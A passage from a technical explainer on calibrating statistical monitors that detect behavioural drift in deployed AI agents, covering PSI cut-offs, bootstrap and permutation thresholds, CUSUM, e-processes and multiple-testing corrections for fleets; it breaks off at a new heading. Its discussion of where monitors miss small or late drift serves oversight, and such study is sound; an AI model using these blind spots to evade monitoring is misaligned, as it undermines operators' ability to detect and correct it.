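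These cut-offs stay the same whatever the amount of data, but the average PSI of an unchanged agent, (k − 1)(1/n + 1/m), falls as the samples grow. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* notes that the number of bins is usually ten. With ten bins and two samples of 200, an unchanged agent has an average PSI of 9 × 0.01, or 0.09, which is just below the first cut-off. The table gives results for other cases, calculated from the chi-squared approximation.

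| Categories | Size of each sample | Average PSI without drift | Threshold for a 5% budget | False alarms at 0.1 | False alarms at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | 0.03 | 0.078 | 1.9% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 200 | 0.09 | 0.169 | 35% | 1.8% |
| 20 | 200 | 0.19 | 0.301 | 95% | 39% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.009 | 0.017 | almost none | almost none |

The same cut-off of 0.1 is fairly strict for an agent with four tools and useless for one with twenty. With a large sample, the evidence of a change can be overwhelming even when the PSI is below the cut-off. In an example Ba constructs, a banking chatbot handles 5,000 requests in each of two weeks, and the share of balance inquiries rises from 25% to 33%. The PSI is 0.036, which counts as little change on the usual scale but is well above the threshold of 0.0038 for a 5% budget. The support agent's shift, with a PSI of 0.073, would also count as very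 slight on *Metric Hub*'s scale.

Potgieter and colleagues simulated the problem with ten equally common categories and an exactly known baseline. With no shift, PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of samples of 50 and in 0.9% of samples of 100. The chi-squared approximation predicts 19% for samples of 50, so even the corrected calculation underestimates false alarms when each category has an expected count of only five. With a shift whose true PSI was 0.1, the measured PSI reached 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50, 4% of samples of 200 and 0.03% of samples of 500.

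They regard the last result as a failure to detect real change. That seems a little harsh, since a true PSI of 0.1 is not a major change on Lewis's scale, and a larger sample measures it more accurately. The results for small samples are harder to defend.

Unlike a significance test, a fixed cut-off addresses whether a change is large enough to matter. With enough data, a significance test will flag a shift of even a tenth of a percentage point. Du Pisanie and colleagues consider rule-of-thumb cut-offs hard to justify statistically, but they also doubt the value of significance tests on the very large samples that banks collect.

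### Allowing for a tolerable shift

Potgieter and colleagues propose a threshold that takes both size and noise into account. The operator first chooses a tolerance δ, the largest change in any one category's share that would be acceptable. The null hypothesis is then that every share lies within δ of its baseline, instead of exactly at its baseline. Their statistic is the chi-squared sum n Σ (p − q)²/q. For a population at the edge of the tolerated region, it follows a *noncentral* chi-squared distribution, which lies further to the right than the ordinary one. The size of the displacement in the worst case, for an even number of categories, is

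λ = nδ² Σ (1/q)

The threshold is the 1 − α quantile of this distribution. The support agent's statistic is 18.3. With no tolerance, the threshold is 7.8, as before. If the operator accepts changes of two percentage points in each tool's share, λ is 2.9 and the threshold rises to about 14, so the check still flags the agent. With a tolerance of three points, the threshold is about 20. The agent then passes, even though searches have fallen by ten points, because a smaller, tolerable shift combined with chance variation could plausibly have produced the observed change.

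Potgieter and colleagues recommend setting δ to a multiple of the standard error of the category share that varies least, which for the support agent is the share of messages sent. With the multiplier of 0.7 they use for bank data, the tolerance is 1.1 percentage points for 200 calls and 0.1 for 20,000. This keeps their approximation valid, but it makes the check sensitive to trivial changes in large samples again. An operator who has a practical reason to tolerate two points should keep δ at two points. The tolerance cannot exceed the smallest baseline share, so it must be small for agents with rarely used tools.

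### Resampling the agent's own records

When no formula gives the statistic's null distribution, the operator can simulate it. If the baseline shares are known, this takes little more than repeated random draws. du Pisanie and colleagues describe the method for banks. For the support agent, the computer would draw 200 calls from the baseline mix, calculate the statistic, and repeat thousands of times. The threshold is the value that 5% of the results exceed. The operator can set it before seeing any current data.

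A permutation test does not require known shares. *AgentProv* (2026), a method for auditing companies that serve models to agents, uses one to compare the tools that two endpoints choose in response to the same prompt templates. For each template, it pools the answers from both endpoints, shuffles the labels showing which endpoint gave each answer, and regroups the answers by their new labels. It then recalculates the overall difference between the two groups. It repeats this process 1,000 times and uses the 95th percentile of the recalculated differences as the threshold. Shuffling within each template keeps differences between templates from affecting the result.

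An operator could do the same with 200 baseline calls and 200 recent ones. If the agent has not changed, the "baseline" and "recent" labels are interchangeable, so the shuffled data show how much two samples differ by chance. The method works for any statistic, including a composite score with awkward weights. It also accounts for the upward bias in KL and JS, because the shuffled values contain the same bias.

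The shuffling must, however, preserve any dependence between calls. *AgentProv* assumes that queries are independent once the template is fixed, which is reasonable for separate probes. Tool calls within one run are not independent, because an agent that has just read a record is more likely to edit it. Suppose that the 200 calls come from 50 runs of four calls each, with a correlation of 0.3 between calls in the same run. The variance then increases by a factor of roughly 1 + 3 × 0.3, or 1.9. Dividing by this factor reduces the support agent's PSI statistic from 14.6 to an effective 7.7, just below the critical value of 7.815, even with an exact baseline. Shuffling whole runs instead of single calls preserves the dependence and raises the threshold accordingly.

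An operator with a long record can also set the threshold directly from past windows. If 19 earlier windows come from an unchanged agent and the new window comes from the same process, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest value. Flagging the new window only when it exceeds all the others gives a false alarm rate of at most 5%, whatever the distribution looks like. This limit assumes that the windows are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

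*ToolChain-CRC* (2026), which applies a related technique to agents, warns that this condition is often too strong. Document collections and APIs change, users ask different questions, and the agent may start using its tools in new ways. A threshold based on last month's windows may then raise alarms about a seasonal change in requests. For such cases, the paper gives an approximate guarantee that includes a term for how far current behaviour has moved from the weighted calibration data. It also recommends reporting the effective number of calibration runs, because a threshold that depends on only a few of them is fragile.

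Some thresholds for agents are not calculated from a null distribution. Wang's monitor for coding agents issues an alert when its score falls below −0.032, a number tuned on 100 synthetic prompts, half of them acceptable and half deviating. This is a sensible way to separate the two kinds of prompt, but it gives little information about how often the monitor would interrupt a user whose prompts are all acceptable. Even if none of the 50 acceptable prompts had caused an alert, the true false alarm rate could be almost 6%.

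### A matched threshold for written reasoning

Narayanan and Nagaraj give the most detailed resampling procedure for agents, which they apply to the cosine distance between average reasoning embeddings. They write for banks, where a separate team must validate a model before use. They sort agents into three tiers by how much harm the agents could do, with agents that execute trades in the top tier and agents that look up reference data in the lowest.

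The baseline, called the "Golden Path", needs at least 500 validated runs for a top-tier agent, 200 for the middle tier and 50 for the lowest. The runs must cover the agent's documented tasks, including edge cases and adversarial inputs, and their embeddings must not vary beyond a set limit. Humans must also read at least 10% of the reasoning and mark it as acceptable. In production, the window is the latest 100 runs.

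To set the threshold, they use a bootstrap, which means drawing repeatedly from the same data with replacement, so that a run can appear more than once. For a top-tier agent, each repetition goes as follows:

1. Draw 500 runs from the validated set and average their embeddings to form an artificial baseline.
2. Draw another 100 runs from the same set and average them to form an artificial window.
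3. Calculate the cosine distance between the two averages.

All the runs come from validated behaviour, so any distance between the averages is noise. After 1,000 repetitions, the threshold is the 1 − α quantile of the distances. Narayanan and Nagaraj call the bootstrap "matched" because the artificial samples have the same sizes as the real ones. Their false alarm budget depends on the tier. An agent that exceeds the threshold only slightly goes to a human reviewer before anyone takes it offline.

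The matching is essential. A simpler method would split the 500 validated runs at random into two halves and measure noise as the distance between them. Narayanan and Nagaraj report that a threshold based on this measure would flag an unchanged top-tier agent about 90% of the time instead of 5%.

The reason is the difference in sample sizes. Calibration compares two halves of 250 runs each, so the noise is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250, or 0.008. In production, the monitor compares 500 baseline runs with 100 recent ones, so the noise is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100, or 0.012. The typical distance in production is therefore 1.5 times that in calibration.

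That difference is enough to flag nine unchanged agents out of ten because the embeddings in the simulation have 128 dimensions. The cosine distance adds up the chance errors in all of them, and a sum of so many small errors varies little relative to its average. The 95th percentile of the calibration distances is only about 20% above their average, so an ordinary window, with a distance 50% above that average, crosses the threshold almost every time. For a statistic with a single dimension, the same mismatch would raise the false alarm rate only from 5% to about 11%. Real embeddings vary less evenly across dimensions than these synthetic ones, so the effect on a real agent would probably fall between these two cases.

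In the lowest tier, the half-split method instead sets the threshold far too high, because splitting 50 baseline runs into two groups of 25 gives 1/25 + 1/25, or 0.08, compared with 1/50 + 1/100, or 0.03, in production. For one drifted agent in the simulation, the half-split threshold was 0.126 and the matched one about 0.052. That agent received only the milder flag under the half-split method, although its reasoning had shifted as much as the others' had.

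### What the simulation can support

Narayanan and Nagaraj tested the procedure on a simulated inventory of 17 agents. They made one top-tier agent fail and introduced drift into its reasoning and the reasoning of the six agents that depended on it directly or indirectly. They left the other ten unchanged. Each agent had one window of 100 runs. The seven drifted agents reached 3.3 to 8.3 times their thresholds, while the ten unchanged agents reached roughly 0.6 to 0.9 times theirs.

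This clean separation doesn't show that the thresholds keep false alarms at the intended rate, because ten unchanged windows are too few. With the chosen false alarm budgets, ten unchanged agents would pass without any false alarms about 55% of the time. If the true false alarm rates were twice as high as intended, this would still happen about 28% of the time. Simulating thousands of unchanged windows would have been easy and far more informative.

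The simulated drift was also large. The simulation added a component of size 0.60 at right angles to the original reasoning. If the original direction has length 1, this turns the average by about 31 degrees and produces a cosine distance of 0.14, about seven times the top-tier threshold of 0.020 to 0.022. Real drift may be much smaller. In the earlier example, where 5% of runs switched to unrelated reasoning, the distance was only 0.0014. The simulation does not show how small a change the monitor could detect.

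The simulation also drew each agent's synthetic embeddings independently around a fixed direction. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that real runs may resemble the ones just before them, change slowly over time or produce more extreme values than the validated set. The bootstrap would then underestimate the noise and set the threshold too low. They suggest resampling blocks of consecutive runs as a possible remedy.

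Even with perfectly independent data, the 5% false alarm rate is only an average over all the baselines the operator might have collected, because the bootstrap draws a new baseline in every repetition. A deployed agent has only one baseline, and any error in it affects every later window.

The false alarm rate depends on how many errors the baseline sample contains. If the support agent is flagged for making at least eight more errors than in a baseline sample of 200, the average false alarm rate is about 4%. With only six errors in the baseline sample, the threshold is 14, and an unchanged agent reaches it in 13% of windows. About one baseline sample in eight contains six errors or fewer. With 14 errors in the sample, the threshold is 22, and false alarms almost disappear, but the check is also much less likely to detect a doubling of the error rate.

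For the reasoning monitor, the risk is greatest in the lowest tier, where the 50 baseline runs account for two-thirds of the noise. For a top-tier agent, the 500 baseline runs account for one-sixth. Only a larger baseline can reduce this part of the noise, since larger production windows don't affect it.

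## How can false alarms be limited when an agent is checked continuously?

Suppose the support agent handles 200 runs a day, and the operator checks each day's runs as a separate window with a 5% false alarm rate. Over 90 days, an unchanged agent has about a 1% chance (0.95<sup>90</sup>) of triggering no false alarms, and the average is 4.5. An operator with 500 unchanged agents gets about 25 false alarms a day and has to pick out any real alarm from among them.

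Some monitoring tools repeat a test in this way. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tried one such rolling z-test on the scores of AI judges, and it raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed probability of a false alarm by the number of checks. For 90 checks and a total of 5%, each check is allowed 0.056%. The support agent's threshold then rises from 16 errors in 200 runs to 22. If the error rate doubles, the test flags 35% of windows instead of 86%. It runs again each day, so it takes almost three days on average to flag the change. The correction also requires the operator to decide in advance when monitoring will end.

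### Overlapping windows and correlated runs

Many operators check more often than the window refills. Suppose the agent handles only 50 runs a day, and the operator examines the latest 200 every day. Consecutive windows share 150 runs, so one unlucky cluster of errors stays in the window for about four days and can cause several alarms in a row. An unchanged agent still triggers an average of 4.5 false alarms in 90 checks, but they bunch together, so the chance of at least one is lower than 99%. It cannot be lower than 69%, because 23 of the 90 windows share no runs with each other, and 1 − 0.95<sup>23</sup> is 0.69.

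Checking after every run instead of once a day creates more chances for a false alarm, though each extra check adds less risk than an independent check would. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, stress that the correlation between successive statistics is too strong to ignore when setting the threshold. An operator can account for this correlation by simulating the whole procedure, with the real window length and checking schedule, on long stretches of unchanged behaviour.

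Correlation between the runs themselves is worse, because it raises the false alarm rate of every check. In the earlier example of tool calls from the same run, correlation multiplied the variance by 1.9. If errors clustered to the same degree, a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms would give about 12%, and 90 daily checks would produce about ten false alarms instead of 4.5.

### Two kinds of guarantee

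The average run length is the mean number of observations until a false alarm when nothing has changed. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 as a measure of false-alarm risk, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of later work in the field. The daily 5% check has an average run length of 20 days, or 4,000 runs, and a 64% chance of raising its first false alarm within that time.

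If the average run length is finite, an unchanged agent will eventually raise a false alarm. A stricter guarantee limits the probability that it ever does. With a limit of 5% per agent, an operator with 500 unchanged agents would see at most 25 falsely flagged, on average, over their whole time in service, while the daily 5% check produces an average of 25 false alarms every day.

The stricter guarantee slows detection, especially of late changes. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) note in *E-detectors* that the delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time of the change, so no single limit on the delay holds for all changes. In *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, Saha and Ramdas (2026) consider the harder case of a monitor that has no baseline and must detect any switch from one steady behaviour to another. Under the stricter guarantee, its average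 delay is infinite, because it must never raise an alarm on most unchanged streams, and a stream that changes after finitely many runs always has some chance of resembling one of them.

A limit on false alarms over a fixed period falls between these two guarantees, and *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) describes it as a common choice in practice. For one family of monitors, Saha and Ramdas prove that a threshold of A gives an average run length of at least A and a probability of at most m/A that a false alarm occurs within the first m observations. At 200 runs a day, an agent completes 18,000 runs in 90 days, so a threshold of 360,000 limits the probability of a false alarm in that period to 5%.

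### Shewhart charts and weighted averages

The oldest method of continuous checking is Walter Shewhart's control chart, which comes from factory quality control in the 1920s. It plots one statistic per sample and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses a fixed limit. Wang and Xie point out that any test for a single window becomes a chart of this type when applied to one window after another. This includes all the single-check thresholds for error rates, tool mixes and reasoning text.

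A common convention is to set the limit three standard deviations from the mean. For the support agent, this is 20 errors in 200 runs, which an unchanged agent reaches in 0.27% of windows, or about once in 375 days. If the error rate doubles, 53% of windows reach the limit. The chart's weakness is that it uses only the current window. Ten days in a row with 15 errors each would be strong evidence of a higher error rate, but none of those days would trigger an alarm.

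An exponentially weighted average keeps some memory of older runs. With x<sub>t</sub> equal to 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the update after each run is

E<sub>t</sub> = (1 − λ)E<sub>t−1</sub> + λx<sub>t</sub>

If λ is 0.01, the latest run has a weight of 1%, which halves after about 69 more runs. After many runs, the average varies about as much as the error rate in a window of 199 runs. Its advantage over a window is that old errors fade gradually instead of dropping out all at once. A smaller λ makes the average steadier and better at detecting small, lasting changes, but slower to respond to large ones. Successive values are almost identical, so the operator has to find the limit for a given average run length by simulation or numerical calculation.

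### From the sequential probability ratio test to CUSUM

In the 1940s Abraham Wald developed a test that collects observations only until the evidence is strong enough. His sequential probability ratio test compares two specific hypotheses, such as error rates of 5% and 10%. Each run adds the logarithm of its probability under the new rate divided by its probability under the old one:

- an error adds ln(0.10/0.05), or 0.693
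- a success adds ln(0.90/0.95), or −0.054

The test ends when the total reaches an upper limit, which supports the 10% hypothesis, or a lower limit, which supports the 5% hypothesis. For a 5% false alarm rate and a 10% chance of missing the change, Wald's approximate limits are ln(0.90/0.05) ≈ 2.89 and ln(0.10/0.95) ≈ −2.25. The test then needs roughly 120 runs on average under either hypothesis, whereas a fixed window with the same error rates needs about 220.

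This suits a single decision, such as whether an updated agent is as reliable as its predecessor. A monitor can't stop once it has concluded that nothing has changed, because the agent may still drift tomorrow. Page's cumulative sum procedure, CUSUM, solves this by resetting the total to zero whenever it would become negative. If z<sub>t</sub> is the amount that run t adds, the rule is

W<sub>t</sub> = max(0, W<sub>t−1</sub> + z<sub>t</sub>), starting from W<sub>0</sub> = 0

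The monitor raises an alarm when W<sub>t</sub> exceeds a threshold b. Six runs of the support agent might go like this:

| Run | Outcome | Calculation | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 0 − 0.054, reset to zero | 0 |
| 2 | Error | 0 + 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 3 | Success | 0.693 − 0.054 | 0.639 |
| 4 | Success | 0.639 − 0.054 | 0.585 |
| 5 | Error | 0.585 + 0.693 | 1.278 |
| 6 | Success | 1.278 − 0.054 | 1.224 |

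About 13 successes cancel one error. At the old error rate, the running total falls by an average of 0.017 per run and keeps returning to zero. At the new rate, it rises by an average of 0.021 per run and eventually crosses any threshold. The monitor needs no fixed window and stores only one number. Because the total never falls below zero, a long period of good behaviour before the change can't offset the errors that follow it.

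### How short can the delay be?

The classical theory measures a monitor by its worst-case average delay in detecting a change, for a given average run length. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that begins when the total is at zero. *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (Lorden, 1971) showed that simple rules of this kind are asymptotically optimal, meaning that no other rule has a noticeably shorter delay when the average run length is very long. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by the same worst-case measure for every average run length. Both results apply to independent observations with known distributions before and after the change.

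The best achievable delay is approximately

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / KL

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new behaviour from the old. It equals the average amount that each run adds to the CUSUM total after the change. When the error rate rises from 5% to 10%, it is

0.10 × ln(0.10/0.05) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.95) = 0.0207 nats per run

For an average run length of 10,000, the formula gives 9.21/0.0207, or about 446 runs. For 100,000 it gives about 557.

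These figures describe a limit and are too pessimistic at practical run lengths. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) gives the bound behind them, which is that CUSUM with threshold b has an average run length of at least e<sup>b</sup>. A threshold of ln(10,000) = 9.21 therefore always gives an average run length of at least 10,000. Wang and Xie's derivation explains why the true average is often much longer. It divides the time before a false alarm into climbs from zero, each of which lasts at least one run and reaches b with a probability of at most e<sup>−b</sup>. A climb by the support agent's total lasts about three runs on average and reaches b with a probability of about 0.04e<sup>−b</sup>. The average run length is therefore about 80e<sup>b</sup>, or about 800,000 runs at a threshold of 9.21.

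If the operator calibrates the threshold to the support agent, a threshold of about 4.9 is enough for an average run length of 10,000, and the delay is about 200 runs. For an average run length of 100,000, the threshold is about 7.1 and the delay about 310 runs. The formula does give the correct slope, with each tenfold increase in the average run length adding ln(10)/0.0207, or 111 runs, to the delay. In simulations with normally distributed data, Halme and Koivunen also found that the delay grew linearly with the logarithm of the average run length, with a slope of one divided by the KL divergence.

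The table compares a calibrated CUSUM with a Shewhart chart that examines consecutive windows of 200 runs. In each row, the two methods have the same average run length. The Shewhart chart's delays are for a change at the start of a window, and they are usually longer if the change comes partway through one.

| Errors needed on the Shewhart chart | Average run length | Delay, Shewhart chart | Delay, CUSUM |
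|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4,500 runs | 235 runs | 165 runs |
| 20 | 75,000 runs | 375 runs | 300 runs |
| 22 | 416,000 runs | 570 runs | 380 runs |

The comparison slightly favors CUSUM because the operator has tuned it to the exact change that occurs. If the error rate rises only to 7%, the total still falls on average and reaches the threshold only through an unlucky cluster of errors. The error rate must exceed about 7.2% for the total to rise on average. Wang and Xie describe several remedies, including running several CUSUMs in parallel, each tuned to a different change, continually re-estimating the new rate from recent data, and searching a recent window for the starting point and size of change that best explain the data. For the window search to be asymptotically optimal, the window must cover at least ln(average run length)/KL observations for the smallest change of interest. By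 this rule, an operator who wants to detect a doubled error rate would keep at least 446 runs.

Underestimating the baseline error rate also makes false alarms more frequent. If the operator believes that the normal error rate is 5% but it is really 6.5%, the CUSUM calibrated to average 10,000 runs between false alarms will average only about 1,300. The total then falls by an average of only 0.0055 per run instead of 0.017, so chance clusters of errors push it to the threshold far more often.

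### Betting against "no change"

To guarantee a low probability of ever raising a false alarm, the operator can use an e-process, which works like a series of bets. The operator starts with one unit of play money and bets before each run that the support agent will fail. An error doubles the money, and a success multiplies it by 0.947. If the error rate is 5%, the bet is fair, because 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 1. The operator can expect to make money only if errors have become more common.

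Shin and colleagues define an e-process as a non-negative quantity whose expected value, if nothing has changed, is at most 1 no matter when the operator decides to stop. Ville's inequality (1939) limits the probability that such a process ever reaches 1/α to α. If the money could reach 20 with a probability above 5%, an operator who always stopped at 20 would end up with more than one unit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The operator can therefore check after every run and raise an alarm at 20, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm is still at most 5%. If the support agent's error rate is 10% from the start, the money reaches 20 after about 160 runs on average.

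The multipliers in this example are the probability ratios from Wald's test, but other bets work too. For a score x between 0 and 1 with baseline mean μ, the operator can multiply the money by 1 + λ(x − μ), where λ is the size of the bet. The bet may depend on earlier scores but not on the next one, and it must be small enough that the money never becomes negative. Like Hoeffding's inequality, this method requires only the range of the scores, but the operator can also bet more when earlier scores have varied little.

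Li uses bets of this form to detect changes in an AI judge that scores a product's answers. The judge repeatedly rescores a fixed set of human-rated answers on five criteria. Separate bets test for a rise and a fall on each criterion. Splitting a total false alarm budget of 10% equally across the ten bets gives each a threshold of 100. The monitor raised false alarms on 2 of 60 unchanged streams. It detected a real update of the judge's model, which shifted scores only slightly, in 97% of runs. Li also calibrated a Page–Hinkley detector, a close relative of CUSUM, on 60 further unchanged streams. The Page–Hinkley detector had a false alarm rate of 8%, within the budget, but detected the update in only 8% of runs. On a second dataset, the detection rate was 83% for the e-process and 40% for Page–Hinkley.

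*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reports a similar test on a question-answering model. The false alarm rate stayed below its 15% target at every time step. When the questions gradually became too hard, the risk passed the permitted level at step 280, and the alarm came at around step 500. Long delays like this are partly due to requiring the guarantee to hold at all times.

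E-processes do not need independent runs. This matters for agents because, as Xie points out, users adapt their prompts to earlier answers and tools create feedback loops, so independence is hard to defend. But each bet must still be fair given everything that has happened so far. If a database outage raises the chance of an error to 30% immediately after another error, each bet placed then multiplies the money by 1.26 on average. The false-alarm guarantee no longer applies, even though the agent's long-run error rate may still be 5%. An operator could reduce this problem by placing one bet per hour or per day on the share of failed runs, but the response would be slower.

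### When the change comes late

The money in a single e-process shrinks while the agent behaves normally. With the support agent's bets, the logarithm of the money falls by about 0.017 per run. After 1,000 unchanged runs it is typically about −16.7, which leaves less than a ten-millionth of a unit. If the error rate then doubles, the money has to grow back from that level to reach 20, and the delay increases from 160 runs to about 970.

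Li's experiments hardly test this weakness. The change came after 300 of 1,200 items, and the monitor rescored one human-rated answer for every five items, so it had placed only about 60 rounds of bets by then. Li's monitor also sizes each bet according to past evidence, which limits losses before a change. An agent that runs unchanged for a year before it drifts would be a harder test.

E-detectors, which Shin and colleagues introduced, avoid the problem by starting a new bet at every run. If L<sub>t</sub> is the multiplier from run t, the total value of all the bets follows the rule

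M<sub>t</sub> = L<sub>t</sub>(M<sub>t−1</sub> + 1)

The added 1 is the unit staked on each new bet. Whenever the agent changes, one of the bets has only just started and has lost nothing. After t runs the operator has staked t units, so the expected total for an unchanged agent is at most t. If the alarm is raised when the total reaches A, the average number of runs before a false alarm (the average run length) is at least A. This version generalises the classical Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. Using only the most valuable bet instead of the total gives a generalised CUSUM.

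With a threshold of 10,000, both versions guarantee an average run length of at least 10,000. For the support agent, the CUSUM version's average run length would be about 800,000, as calculated above. The summed version's would be between 10,000 and about 20,000, because a single run can at most roughly double the total. Shin and colleagues recommend the summed version when the operator has too little stable history to calibrate a threshold, because at the same threshold it never raises the alarm later than the CUSUM version.

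Restarting gives up the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, because the operator keeps adding money. To keep that limit, the operator can divide a single unit among all possible starting times. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) gives the example of betting 1/(j(j + 1)) starting at run j. These stakes add up to 1, but a bet that starts late is tiny and has to grow much more to reach the alarm threshold. The table shows average delays for the support agent after its error rate doubles.

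| Unchanged runs before the change | Single bet | Divided stake | CUSUM, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | at most 190 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 970 | at most 830 | at most 200 |
| 10,000 | 8,250 | at most 1,050 | at most 200 |

The first two methods have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The CUSUM has an average run length of 10,000, so it would probably have raised at least one before the change in the last row. An operator who can tolerate an occasional false alarm gets much faster detection with the CUSUM. The stricter guarantee makes more sense when a flag automatically suspends an agent that many people rely on.

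### Several channels and many agents

A monitor usually tracks several measures, and each one can raise a false alarm. With 12 independent measures and a 5% threshold on each, a single check of an unchanged agent raises at least one false alarm 46% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% equally among the measures, which lowers the threshold for each to 0.42%. The support agent's error threshold then rises to 20, and the share of windows flagged after the error rate doubles falls from 86% to 53%. The correction keeps the chance of any false alarm in a check at or below 5% however the measures depend on one another, but it is stricter than necessary if they nearly duplicate each other.

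Splitting the false-alarm budget across agents and days as well makes drift much harder to detect. For 500 agents over 90 days, each check is allowed a false-alarm probability of about one in a million. The threshold becomes 28 errors, and only 4% of windows reach it when the error rate has doubled.

Correcting for multiple channels or agents delays detection less when evidence is cumulative, because multiplying the threshold of an e-process by their number adds only the logarithm of that number to the evidence needed. For the support agent, 12 channels add ln(12)/0.0207, or about 120 runs, to the detection delay, and 500 agents add about 300. The false-alarm budget can also be split unequally. Giving half of it to one important channel adds 34 runs to that channel's delay and 150 to the delay on each of the other eleven.

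A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the agents by p-value, the probability that an unchanged agent would deviate at least as much. With 500 agents and a 5% limit, it finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most r × 0.0001, and flags the r agents with the smallest p-values. The cutoff is 0.0001 if one agent is flagged, the same as with Bonferroni, but rises to 0.005 if 50 are. An operator with a large fleet may prefer this approach because two false alarms among 50 flags waste little of a reviewer's time.

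Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that, under continuous checking, any monitor with a finite average run length has a worst-case false discovery rate of 100%. If no agent has changed and the operator waits for the first flag, every flag at that moment is false. In their simulations of 100 unchanged streams, an existing method meant to keep the false discovery rate at 5% at any fixed time had a rate of 91% when the operator reported at the first alarm.

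One proposal is to limit the error in proportion to the expected length of monitoring. Each stream gets an e-detector, which accumulates evidence of a change. The monitor flags the r streams with the most evidence if each one's e-detector has reached KH/(qr), where K is the number of streams, H is the maximum number of monitoring steps, and q is the false discovery rate the operator accepts. With 100 streams, 400 steps and a 5% limit, the threshold is 800,000/r. The Bonferroni version requires each flagged stream to reach 800,000.

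These rules were compared on simulated data in which either 10 or 50 streams shifted by half a standard deviation at step 101. The table shows how many steps each rule needed to identify 80% of the changed streams.

| Rule | False alarm within 400 steps when nothing changes | Delay, 10 streams changed | Delay, 50 streams changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction for the number of streams | 97% | 61 | 68 |
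| Bonferroni | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| False discovery rate | 3% | 85 | 77 |

Making no correction for the number of streams gives the shortest detection delays, but it almost guarantees a false alarm. A Bonferroni correction makes the delay about two-thirds longer. Controlling the false discovery rate lengthens it by 38% when ten streams have changed and by only 13% when half of them have, because each stream that has clearly changed reduces the evidence needed to flag the others. Bonferroni gives a stronger guarantee, since it limits the expected number of false flags rather than their share of all flags.

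When many agents run on the same model, a provider's update can affect all of them at once. The operator may then want to know quickly that something has changed, even without knowing which agents are affected. Halme and Koivunen describe a rule that adds up the CUSUM totals of all the streams and raises an alarm when the sum crosses a threshold. Dandapanthula and Ramdas found that rules of this kind usually respond sooner than rules that identify the changed streams, especially when many have changed. Halme and Koivunen's simulations show the same trade-off as the choice between averaging channels and taking the largest. With 100 streams, methods designed for changes in a few streams were fastest when only one changed, but lost their advantage as more changed.

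An operator who does not know in advance how each channel will shift pays a further price. Under certain conditions, Halme and Koivunen report, the evidence needed grows from ln(average run length) to about

ln(average run length) + (K/2) × ln(ln(average run length))

for K channels, apart from a constant. With 12 channels and an average run length of 10,000, the first term is 9.2 and the second is 13.3. Not knowing the form of the drift can therefore add more to the delay than the false alarm limit does, which is a reason to monitor a few well-chosen measures instead of everything the telemetry contains.

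## How should false alarms be traded against missed drift?

A false alarm budget limits how often a monitor raises false alarms, but not how often it misses drift. When the support agent's error rate doubles, a threshold of 16 errors in 200 runs flags 86% of windows, and a threshold of 28 flags 4%. To choose between them, the operator has to consider how likely drift is and how much harm a false alarm or a missed drift would do.

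### Power and the size of the window

The table gives exact binomial results for several thresholds and window sizes, assuming independent runs and a baseline known exactly.

| Runs in window | Errors needed for a flag | False alarms | Windows flagged after the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 24% | 75% |
| 50 | 6 | 3.8% | 38% |
| 100 | 8 | 13% | 79% |
| 100 | 10 | 2.8% | 55% |
| 200 | 16 | 4.4% | 86% |
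| 200 | 20 | 0.27% | 53% |
| 200 | 28 | 1 in a million | 4% |
| 400 | 28 | 4.8% | 98.5% |
| 400 | 32 | 0.67% | 92.5% |

Only a larger window reduces false alarms and raises power at the same time. With the cut-off fixed at errors in 8% of runs, enlarging the window from 50 runs to 400 cuts false alarms from 24% to 0.67% and raises power from 75% to 92.5%. A more complex rule would not help, because Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that a test based on the ratio of the results' probabilities with and without drift has the highest possible power for its false alarm rate. For independent runs, that test is equivalent to counting errors.

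The number of runs an operator needs is roughly

n ≈ ((z<sub>α</sub>√(q(1 − q)) + z<sub>β</sub>√(p(1 − p))) / (p − q))²

where q is the baseline rate, p is the rate after the change, and z<sub>α</sub> and z<sub>β</sub> are normal quantiles for the false alarm budget and the power. Both are 1.645 for 5% false alarms and 95% power. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% then takes about 290 runs, or a day and a half for an agent that handles 200 runs a day. Detecting a rise to 7% takes about 1,500 runs, more than a week. The usual threshold of 16 errors in 200 runs would catch that smaller rise in only 33% of windows.

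Removing errors with a known outside cause can sometimes improve drift detection without requiring more runs. Suppose three of the five percentage points in the baseline error rate come from an outside search service that logs its own outages. If the operator removes those errors, the baseline falls to 2%, and drift that adds five points raises it to 7%. An alarm set to trigger at 8 or more errors in 200 runs now has a 4.9% false alarm rate and 97% power.

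Correlated runs do the opposite, because each one adds less new information. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) replace the number of runs n with an effective number, n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between consecutive outcomes. They propose this as an optional correction to a test of whether an agent blocks one group of customers more often than others, but it applies equally well to errors. With a correlation of 0.3, 200 runs count as only 108, so the 100-run rows of the table describe the check better than the 200-run rows.

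### Most flags are wrong when drift is rare

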